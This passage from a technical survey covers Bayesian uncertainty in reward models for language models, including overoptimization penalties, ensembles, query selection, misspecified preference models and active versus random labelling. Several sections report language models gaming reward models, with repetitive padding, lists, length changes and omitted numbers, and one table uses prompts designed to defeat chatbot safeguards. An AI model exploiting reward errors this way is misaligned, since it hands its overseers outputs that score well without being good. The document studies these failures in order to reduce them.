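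Penalizing uncertainty reduces the problem because it lowers the scores of unusual answers most. On average, the top unusual answer out of 1,000 candidates scores 7.9 and the top familiar one 3.6. Subtracting three standard deviations of the error changes these scores to −1.1 and 2.1, so the familiar answer is chosen. The penalty is a rough substitute for the correct posterior mean, which already discounts unreliable scores. A developer with the exact posterior mean would need a penalty only to be risk-averse.

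Another remedy is to limit the search. Khalaf and colleagues tune the number of candidates, n, or choose randomly among the candidates with a preference for high scores. Neither method needs an uncertainty estimate for each output, but both need some outputs with known true rewards to find the best setting. Their theorem says that as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so the best n should be easy to find. They call a rise and fall inevitable in their abstract, but the theorem also allows steady improvement. The theorem also seems to need a further condition, because the true reward in the model above changes direction twice, falling after about ten candidates but climbing back to 1.4 with a million.

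### Testing the penalties

Yang and colleagues used the Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters to apply penalties in best-of-n. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons for a 70-million-parameter reward model. The smaller model then ranked answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts.

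Without a penalty, the true reward eventually fell as n grew. In an extreme case from the reinforcement learning runs, the language model answered a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community with a long text that kept repeating phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The small reward model gave it 7.1 and the large one −0.9.

Yang and colleagues tried subtracting either k standard deviations or k times the variance from the estimated reward. The variance penalty lowers the scores of the most uncertain outputs more heavily. Both penalties improved the true reward considerably and by about the same amount, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. An ensemble without a penalty also did much better than a single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further.

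These results support the penalty, but they come from one pair of small models and a simulated annotator. The benefit also depends on k, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to choose some other way.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward model ensembles using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

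For each task and model size, all 25 reward models predicted held-out choices about equally well, with a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on both the summarization and the dialogue task, two models with different pretraining ranked different outputs first among 16 candidates more than half the time. The comparisons used for training had left much about the rewards undetermined, and accuracy on held-out choices didn't show this.

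The next table gives results for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts for which an even larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one.

| Reward model used to select the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

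Penalising disagreement between the fits added little to the benefit of averaging them. The plain mean usually performed best or close to best, though subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly for smaller models on the summarisation task. The worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, as expected if the average is closer to the posterior mean than any single fit is.

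Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models against the ensembles with reinforcement learning, which moves outputs much further from the original model than best-of-n does. They found five ways in which the language models exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared:

- About half of a chatbot's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
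- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of matching text between a summary and its source also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became very short.
- Those news summaries also left out most specific numbers.

No rule that combines the scores of an ensemble's members can correct an error they all make. If five members all give a bad answer a reward of 3, its mean and worst case are both 3 and its standard deviation is 0. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the outputs. They warn that dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness. An earlier study by Coste and colleagues, which used synthetic preference labels, was more positive and found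 that ensembles mitigated overoptimization effectively.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect unfamiliar answers directly. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the features that a frozen reward model computes for typical answers. The predictor should do worse on answers unlike those it was trained on. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward and then picks the answer with the highest result.

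They trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). They tested it on new problems of the same kind, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for whichever n worked best and for n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
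| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution reduced overoptimization. On GSM8K, it improved accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 and by 3.3 points when each method used its best n. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% gain, but they seem to have compared caution at its best n with the plain reward model at n = 512.

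The penalty alone did better than the penalty and reward combined on both harder test sets. Using the penalty alone means picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward, so the reward model made the choice of answers worse there. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and lacked the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

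Caution is best understood as a detector of unfamiliar outputs. Its prediction error isn't a posterior over rewards. The predictor isn't trained on preferences, so its error can't show which rewards are plausible given the annotators' choices, and there are no reward functions to sample. More comparisons of two familiar answers would settle which is better without changing either answer's error. The error somewhat resembles the variance from a Laplace approximation, since both tend to be large for outputs unlike the training data. But a more accurate predictor made caution slightly worse, apparently because it also reproduced the features of unusual answers.

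*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead proposes a method that keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the language model's own by rejecting some high-scoring candidates at random. In theory and in the paper's experiments, its performance doesn't decline as n grows, unlike best-of-n's. Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, and note that it rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

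### The cost of caution

Any of these penalties will also reject good but unusual outputs. A reward model may not reliably distinguish an original proof or an unexpectedly apt joke from an exploit if its training data contained nothing similar.

Suppose a system faces 1,000 prompts, each with a safe answer worth 1 and a risky answer like the version of B that is worth 5 or 0. Always choosing the safe answer gives a total of 1,000. If the risks are independent, always choosing the risky one gives about 1,250, with a standard deviation of only 68, so being cautious on each prompt would almost certainly lower the total.

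But if one flaw in the reward model affects all the prompts, the risky answers might all be worth 5 or all be worth 0, and choosing them would give a total of zero three quarters of the time. A penalty makes more sense in this case, but the penalties above are calculated for one output at a time, so they can't be used to distinguish this case from the earlier one. Posterior samples can be used to tell the two apart if they capture how the errors on different prompts are related.

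A penalty also stops the system from learning about the outputs it rejects, unless annotators compare them separately, so it makes sense to use an exploratory rule to choose comparisons and a cautious one to choose what users see.

### Showing several outputs

Some systems can show a user two or more outputs and let them pick. Suppose we add an answer A′ that is nearly a copy of A and is known to have a reward of 0.9. A and A′ now have the two highest posterior means, but a user who sees both picks A and gets 1.0. A user who sees A and B gets 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, which averages to 1.5.

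If users pick accurately, the value of a set of outputs is the expected reward of its best member. We estimate this by finding the highest reward in the set under each posterior sample and averaging the results. A set is therefore more valuable when it includes outputs that are good under different reward functions, like films 1 and 2 in the earlier example.

The number of possible sets grows quickly, but a greedy search works well. It starts with the output that has the highest mean reward and repeatedly adds the one that raises the set's value most. If users pick accurately and rewards aren't negative, the search achieves at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63% for sets of any size.

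Users who make mistakes benefit less from being shown a set of outputs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user who sees A and A′ picks A only 52% of the time and gets 0.95 on average, which is worse than seeing A alone. A user who sees A and B gets 1.24 on average, compared with 1.5 for a user who makes no mistakes.

### The best set to show and the best question to ask

The comparison of A with B was also the most valuable question in the four-answer example. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that this holds generally when users answer accurately. The best set of k outputs to show is also the best set to ask about, if the aim is to improve a single later recommendation. One can prove it in four steps:

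1. Asking about a set is worth at least as much as showing it, because the system can always recommend whatever the user picks.
2. Take any question, and for each possible answer, write down the output that the system would recommend next. Put these outputs in a new set.
3. A user who picks accurately from the new set does at least as well as if the system had asked the question and then recommended an output.
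4. The best set to show is therefore worth at least as much as the best question. By step 1, it is worth at least as much again when used as a question, so no question can beat it.

For example, suppose the system asks an accurate user to compare A′ with B, then recommends B if B wins and A otherwise. The expected reward is 1.5, so this question is as good as comparing A with B. But showing the user A′ and B gives only about 1.43, because the user would sometimes get 0.9 where A would have given 1. Step 2 replaces A′ with A, which gives the best set both for asking a question and for presenting outputs.

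The result depends on the kind of mistakes users make. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, cover three cases:

| How users pick | Is the best set to show also the best question? |
|---|---|
| Always the best output | Yes |
| Each inferior output with the same small probability, however bad it is | Yes, among sets of up to k outputs |
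| According to the Bradley-Terry model | Nearly, with a bounded loss |

The bound for the Bradley-Terry model comes from the reward a user loses by picking the wrong output. If the rewards of two outputs differ by z, the user picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^z) and loses z. The expected loss, z/(1 + e^z), is greatest at z = 1.28, where it is 0.28. It is smaller when the rewards are closer because each mistake loses less, and smaller when they are further apart because mistakes are rarer. The bound rises to 0.46 for three outputs and about 1.1 for ten.

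A loss of 0.28 can be large compared with the value of a question. In the four-answer example, the best question is worth only 0.24, so the bound alone wouldn't rule out a worthless question, though A and B happen to be the best pair both to show and to ask about. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples with very noisy answers, the best pair to show was worth 0.005 as a question, while the best question was worth 0.020.

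Searching for the best set is faster than searching for the best question, because calculating a set's value doesn't require finding the best output again after every possible answer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports an experiment with 506 options in which an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best set. The greedy search took 0.93 seconds. Repeating step 2 until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but this method can get stuck at a set that isn't the best. The theorem also explains why the shortcut described earlier, choosing comparisons by the expected reward of the pair's better member, works.

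All of this looks only one question ahead. It doesn't show that the same sets are best for a long series of questions.

### Learning one user's taste

A reward model fitted to many people's choices may be a poor guide to what one person wants. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, try to find a good answer for one user with 5 to 20 comparisons. Their system, UserAlign, generates a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images and describes each with features from a pretrained network. It assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of these features and repeats the following steps:

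1. Fit the weights to the user's choices so far, and take the output with the highest reward.
2. Among all weights that are still plausible, find the ones under which some other output beats it by the most.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop and show the output from step 1.
4. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two outputs.

UserAlign keeps a set of plausible weights without giving them probabilities, so it isn't Bayesian. A version that allowed for Bradley-Terry noise had better guarantees but needed too many questions. The practical version treats every choice as correct and discards all weights that contradict it. This is fast, but a single mistake can eliminate the user's true weights. If a user answers wrongly 10% of the time, ten answers contain at least one mistake with probability 65%. The harm may be limited, because people make most of their mistakes when comparing outputs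 they like about equally.

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people online. Half of them chose according to a short description of a fictional person, and the other half followed their own tastes. At the end, participants compared the selected output with the generator's default output. These are the win rates for people who followed their own tastes, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points:

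| Selection method | Food advice, 5 questions | Food advice, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output, no questions | 44% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| Random questions, then the best fit | 73% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| UserAlign | 79% | 86% | 80% | 82% |

Asking a few questions clearly helps, and random questions with a point estimate provide most of the gain, raising the win rate by about 30 points. Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones added 9 points for food advice after ten questions, a little less than two standard errors of the difference. The advantage for images was too small to distinguish from chance, although it was larger among participants who played a fictional person.

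UserAlign starts from scratch with every request. A Bayesian system could instead base its prior on other people's preferences or the same user's earlier choices. This should matter most when there is time for only a few questions.

### When to stop asking

UserAlign's rule ends the questioning when no plausible alternative beats the current choice by more than ε. The rule depends only on the largest possible improvement, however unlikely. In the four-answer example, B could be better than A by 2, so the questioning would continue until the responses completely ruled out B's higher reward. The study with human participants used a fixed number of questions, so only the experiments with simulated users tested the stopping rule.

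With a posterior, the system can compare the value of the next question with its cost, such as the user's time. Suppose each question costs 0.1. Comparing A with B is worth 0.24, so the system should ask. What it does next depends on the answer:

- If B wins, the probability that its reward is 3 rises to 0.52. Asking again is worth about 0.23, so the system continues.
- If A wins, that probability falls to 0.05. The system would show A after either answer to another comparison, so the comparison is worth nothing and the system stops.

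Like the earlier stopping rule based on information gain, this one can stop too early. After A wins, B could still become the better choice by winning the next two comparisons. But those two comparisons together are worth only about 0.01, so stopping is correct in this case.

A simple check can show, without looking further ahead, that it is safe to stop asking questions. Asking more questions can raise the expected reward by at most the expected difference between the reward of the best output and that of the current choice. This difference is 0.5 at the start of the example and falls to 0.10 after A wins once. If the penalty for asking one question is larger than this difference, no series of questions is worth asking. The difference is easy to estimate from posterior samples by subtracting the current choice's reward from the highest reward in each sample and averaging the results.

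A system that shows sets of outputs can also leave the decision to the user, as Viappiani and Boutilier point out. Each set contains the best outputs found so far and serves as the next question, so the user can choose one and stop at any time.

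## When the preference model itself is wrong

Every posterior described so far assumes that the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for one of the reward functions it covers. If they don't, the posterior still has to integrate to 1, so it assigns all its probability to wrong reward functions. Its width then measures only how well the data distinguish between these wrong functions.

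Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the function closest to the truth in KL divergence. If annotators pick A with probability q and the model gives probability p, the divergence for that pair is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The relevant distance is the average of this over the pairs that annotators compare.

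*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the result for a finite list of hypotheses, which makes it easy to check. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 0.8, but the model allows only 0.7 or 0.95, with equal prior probability. If A wins 80 of 100 comparisons, the posterior odds are about 90,000 to 1 in favour of 0.7. More data would raise these odds further, even though 0.7 is wrong.

The theorem has conditions, such as enough prior probability near the closest function. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that need additional conditions. The theorem also assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution, which suits randomly chosen pairs judged by different people but not pairs chosen in response to earlier answers.

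### Annotators who disagree

Suppose half of the annotators value A at 1.5 and B at −1.5, and the other half value them the other way round. Each annotator picks their favourite 95% of the time. If each comparison goes to a new, randomly chosen annotator, A wins about half of them. In a model with a single shared reward difference d and a standard normal prior, the posterior for d then concentrates around 0, which would mean that annotators are indifferent, although none of them are. It is 0 ± 0.20 after 100 evenly split answers and 0 ± 0.02 after 10,000.

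When annotators are evenly split between two outputs, 0.5 is the correct forecast of the next random annotator's choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula can hold even when all the randomness comes from differences between annotators, provided those differences follow a logistic distribution. But a single reward model shared by all annotators treats their disagreement as noise in the labels.

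The mistake matters when the system interacts with the same person more than once. An annotator asked to make the same comparison again would repeat their first choice 91% of the time, while the shared model predicts 50%. Asking a user to compare A with B before showing them one of the two would raise that user's expected reward from 0 to 1.36, but the expected gain calculated from the shared posterior is zero.

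The posterior can even be overconfident about the average, because the model treats answers from the same person as independent. If 50 annotators answer 20 times each, the model counts 1,000 independent answers, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.06. But the fitted d would vary by about 0.26 across repeated studies, because the number of people recruited from each group would vary.

With more outputs, the shared reward ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a separate, freely fitted score for each output. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning then shifts a language model towards outputs with high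 Borda counts.

The ranking by fitted reward can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users don't need to hear about grants for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 when the chatbot mentions the grants and the rest lose 1. The average benefit of mentioning them is 1.2, but 80% of choices favor leaving them out, so the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for mentioning them than for leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

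Real disagreement often has this kind of structure. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analysed two datasets with repeated human judgments and found that annotators often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around a mean. Zhou and Biyik give the same explanation for their methods' poor fit to crowdsourced choices.

### Modelling the disagreement

One remedy is a hierarchical model, which treats each annotator's reward as a shared reward plus a personal deviation and learns from the data how large deviations usually are. Predictions for a person start close to the average and move toward their own choices as they give more answers. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model for clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same idea to people who use a 0–100 rating scale differently, and warns that pooling their ratings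 fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

If people fall into a few camps, a mixture of several reward functions may fit better. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, computed a posterior over both the reward functions and the share of answers that come from each. They used rankings because anonymous pairwise comparisons may not identify a mixture. In the two-camp example, an even split between A and B is equally consistent with one indifferent camp. Rankings of six options are enough to identify two reward functions. Recording who gave each answer also helps because, like a ranking, it shows which comparisons came from the same person.

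Myers and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked simulated moon landings. Before each ranking, the researchers told them to favour either a soft landing or a long time in the air, but didn't give the program this information. In the second, 13 pairs of participants ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on a shelf, each according to their own taste. The table gives the average log-likelihood of new rankings after 15 randomly chosen questions.

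| Study | Single reward function | Mixture of two | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | −8.23 | −5.91 | < 0.001 |
| Banana | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

Assigning equal probability to all 720 possible orders would score −6.58, so the single reward did worse than random guessing in the first study. But that reward was a crude estimate, the sum of the features of people's top choices, rescaled to a fixed length. A proper Bayesian fit of one reward function would probably have done better. Choosing questions by information gain under the mixture matched the final accuracy of random questions with about 35% fewer rankings in the first study and 10% fewer in the second.

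The number of reward functions has to be set in advance, but it may not need to be exact. When simulated answers came from five reward functions, only the model with a single reward function did significantly worse than the other models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a distribution of rewards for each output, which represents how its value varies with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the model. This distribution isn't a posterior, and it doesn't shrink to a point with unlimited data. To represent both kinds of uncertainty, a developer would need a posterior over such distributions.

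They tested the method on Anthropic's crowdsourced comparisons, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One measure, r², is the share of the variation in reward that the text accounts for. With normal distributions, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without data on which instruction each annotator had received. Ordinary inconsistency also lowers r², because the method has no separate term for noise.

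They then checked how often each reward model, trained on the combined data, preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards:

| Score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean of a normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Its 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Mean of a categorical distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
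| Its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the distribution helped only when the developer used its lower tail. Ranking answers by a low percentile favours those that score acceptably under both instructions. This suits safety but would be a poor general rule for handling differences in taste.

### The wrong amount of noise

Assuming the wrong noise scale for all annotators does little harm if the rewards can grow or shrink to compensate. The error matters when a method fixes the size of the rewards, as Brown and colleagues did by rescaling the weights to length 1. Assuming that annotators are more careful than they are then makes the posterior too narrow.

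When some annotators are less careful than others, there may be no single set of rewards that fits their combined choices. Suppose everyone agrees that A's reward is 3 higher than B's and B's is 3 higher than C's, but half of the annotators guess at random. A then beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit puts A 0.71 above B and B 0.71 above C, which predicts 67% for those two pairs and 80% for A against C.

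The usual remedy is to estimate the carefulness factor β separately for each annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes this method in its comparison. An annotator who guesses gets a β near 0, so their answers barely affect the rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun note that one β per person can be too simple, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others.

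Noise can also depend on which pair is being compared. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. Near-copies differ in only a few details, which makes the better one easier to pick. The standard Bradley-Terry scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved this error but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

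### Intransitive choices

Even if every annotator is consistent, a group's choices can form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank the outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the posterior concentrates on equal rewards for all three outputs as data accumulate.

If preferences are cyclic only when pooled across people, a mixture model or per-person variables can recover the individual rankings. If individuals have cyclic preferences, no reward function can represent them. Wu and Liu's method, which gives each pair its own win probability, still works, but one pair's results can't help predict another's.

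### Features that leave something out

A last-layer posterior covers only rewards that the frozen features can express. If two answers differ in accuracy but have identical features, their reward difference is exactly 0 in every prior and posterior sample. The information gain from comparing them is also 0, so an acquisition rule based on information gain will not favor the pair that would expose the problem.

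More often, the missing property is correlated with one that the features include. Suppose annotators always pick the more accurate answer, the features record only which answer is longer, and the longer answer is the accurate one 80% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, the weight on being longer is about 1.4 ± 0.08. If a language model then learns to pad its answers until length is unrelated to accuracy, the reward model will still give the longer answer an 80% chance of winning. An ensemble built on the same features will make the same error.

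Training adapters or the whole network lets the features change. Alternatively, adding an independent random term to each output's reward keeps some uncertainty about every pair, though it can't identify which property the features are missing.

### Choosing questions when the model is right

Acquisition rules deliberately collect an unrepresentative set of comparisons. With a correct model, this doesn't bias the posterior. Let qₜ be the t-th question and yₜ its answer. The probability of the whole record is

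∏ p(qₜ | earlier questions and answers) × p(yₜ | qₜ, r).

The first factor describes how the program picks questions. It depends on the record so far but not on the unknown reward r, so it cancels when we normalise the posterior. Myers and colleagues use this argument for their mixture model.

The argument holds only if the developer keeps every answer. A company that tests ten chatbots and reports only the winner's comparisons breaks this condition. Annotators who skip pairs they find close also break it, unless the model accounts for the skipping.

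### Confidence intervals

Frequentist methods measure how an estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole study, so the way the program picks comparisons matters. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a program compares them once, then a second time only if A loses. Over many repetitions of this procedure, A's observed win rate averages 0.625, although its true chance of winning is 0.5.

In the same study, a posterior based on a uniform prior gives A an average win probability of 0.52. Bayesian inference guarantees that such estimates are right on average over the win probabilities the prior describes, but not that they are right for each one separately.

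*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the website samples pairs adaptively, favouring those whose votes would narrow the confidence intervals most. To correct for this when estimating win rates, it divides each vote by the probability with which it chose that pair. For the Bradley-Terry scores, it uses "sandwich" standard errors, which replace the covariance matrix H⁻¹ used in the Laplace approximation with H⁻¹JH⁻¹, where J measures how much the log-likelihood gradient varies between votes. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, J and H are about equal. If it is wrong, the sandwich errors still measure the uncertainty about the closest fit, but not how far that fit is from the truth.

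Confidence intervals can also become less reliable as data accumulate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) simulated evaluations based on Arena matches, with language models as judges. With one judge and one wording of the instructions, 95% intervals worked reasonably well for samples of 100 but contained the true value only 78% of the time for samples of 2,000. The larger samples narrowed the intervals but did not remove the error specific to that judge and wording. Averaging over several judges and wordings kept coverage at 95% or more.

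For reward models, Liu, Lu and Sun derive confidence intervals for a shared reward when annotators differ in reliability. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, inference that also accounts for adaptive data collection is still a largely open problem.

### Choosing questions when the model is wrong

The closest wrong reward function depends on which pairs annotators compare, because the KL divergence is an average over those pairs. Suppose the program never compares A with C in the cycle above. The posterior then converges on A as the best output, with B's reward 0.69 lower than A's and C's 1.39 lower. It gives A an 80% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 33%. Leaving out a different pair would make B or C appear best. Double Thompson sampling could easily leave out a pair this way, since it rarely selects an output that seems to be the worst.

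*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores assume an unbiased sampling process. This assumption is stricter than necessary if the model is right and nobody discards answers, but it is reasonable if the model might be wrong.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured the effect in simulated choices between a gamble and a sure payoff of zero. Their model assumed that people maximise expected utility. In each of 1,000 simulations, they chose 100 questions from a pool of 200, either at random or by information gain. When the simulated people maximised expected utility, both methods reached the same accuracy, but information gain reached it faster. When they followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, information gain led to systematically worse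 predictions than random questions.

Assuming noisier choices reduced this bias. In a simpler regression problem, Sloman and colleagues found nearly the same improvement when they kept the original questions and changed only the assumed noise, so most of the benefit came from less confident fitting rather than better questions. But assuming more noise also makes the model learn less from each answer.

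Another approach changes the acquisition rule. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the prediction error into three terms: the error of the best available model, the distance between that model and the current fit, and whether these two errors reinforce each other. Its rule multiplies information gain by two factors. One favours questions similar to those the model will be used on later, and the other favours questions on which the current fit disagrees with a second model trained to differ from it.

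The rule had the lowest error in three simulated problems, none of which involved preferences. In two of them it also chose the least representative questions, so representativeness can't explain all the gain. The theory behind the second factor seems to need another assumption, because the size of a disagreement doesn't show in which direction the model is wrong.

A simpler precaution is to choose a fixed share of the pairs at random. Every pair then has some chance of selection, so dividing by selection probabilities, as Chatbot Arena does, can correct for how pairs were chosen. That correction can't work with a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair, because every other pair has a probability of zero. The random pairs are also the only ones that provide a fair test of the model's predictions.

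## Tests against random selection in language-model training

Random selection needs no posterior and almost no computation, so an acquisition rule is worth using only if it reaches the same quality with clearly fewer labels. Some studies of language models report large savings in labels, but in others the rule did worse than random selection.

### Early results

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between one- or two-second video clips. They asked about the pairs of clips on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. According to Gleave and Irving, this improved efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation, report that it worsened performance in some tasks, and say the value of information would be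 a better criterion.

Gleave and Irving tried similar rules on a language model with 417 million parameters. The rules used predictive uncertainty, Thompson sampling and the variance across an ensemble. Each rule chose 4,096 of about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Over five runs each, none did significantly better than random choice.

The likely reason was either that all the comparisons were about equally informative or that the ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to which were more informative. To check the ensemble, Gleave and Irving replaced the human annotators with a reward model, which gave them the correct choice probability for every pair. They then measured whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were worst. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement predicted error only weakly.

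They suspect that shared pretraining made the members too alike. They didn't test this, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit it. The fixed pool may also have limited the gain, since the program couldn't create more informative pairs. BAL-PM later needed a third fewer labels on the same Reddit comparisons, but only with its bonus for varied prompts.

### Online updates and uncertainty

Asghari and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model in four ways, which helps to show where their tenfold saving comes from:

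| Training | When the language model changes | Which responses the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | after all the labels are in | two random responses from the original model |
| Periodic | every 25,600 labels, starting again from the original model | two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | every 64 labels | two random responses out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed | every 64 labels | the infomax pair out of 16 from the current model |

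Using 100 ensemble members and fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed training matched offline training with 200,000.

Online training without the ensemble also did much better than offline training, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving in labels. The difference between online and information-directed training best measures that part. Asghari and colleagues plot this difference and call it large, but they don't give it as a number of labels.

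In earlier versions of online updating, the language model's win rate rose at first and then collapsed. The training signal for a response is the predicted chance that it beats another response, minus 1/2. Asghari and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to this signal. Both online systems use the nudge, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

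In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. Infomax selects the pair "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair whose choice probability varies least across the ensemble is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Infomax avoids pairs like the second, but random selection sometimes wastes a label on one.

However, this example comes from the ensemble's initial weights, before it had learned from any choices. Its members disagreed about "positive" and "Neutral" only because the two responses have different features. A rule that picks the two least similar responses might therefore achieve some of the same gain without a posterior, but none of the four systems uses one.

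Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match offline training on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted each win rate with the curve

1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each system. The gain grows with n if b is larger for information-directed training than for offline training. To rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve a long way, because there were only 200,000 training prompts and a billion is 5,000 times as many.

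The raters were simulated too, by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The same reward model determined the final win rates. It sampled each choice using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the preference model exactly matched how the choices were made. Annotators who disagree with each other or make choices that don't fit the formula could reduce the saving.

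### Selecting for large quality gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, presented at ICML, that infomax and double Thompson sampling can be worse than random choice. In their system, 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answer about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picks two of the 30 answers for a large language model to judge. The uncertainty estimates come from an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model.

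Each rule produces its own dataset of comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train an ordinary reward model.

They also propose two new rules, which look for pairs with a large difference in quality:

- Double reverse Thompson sampling draws two posterior samples. It takes the answer that one sample scores highest and the answer that the other scores lowest.
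- DeltaUCB gives each answer a range of plausible rewards, from k standard deviations below the ensemble's mean to k above. It picks the pair with the largest distance between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's.

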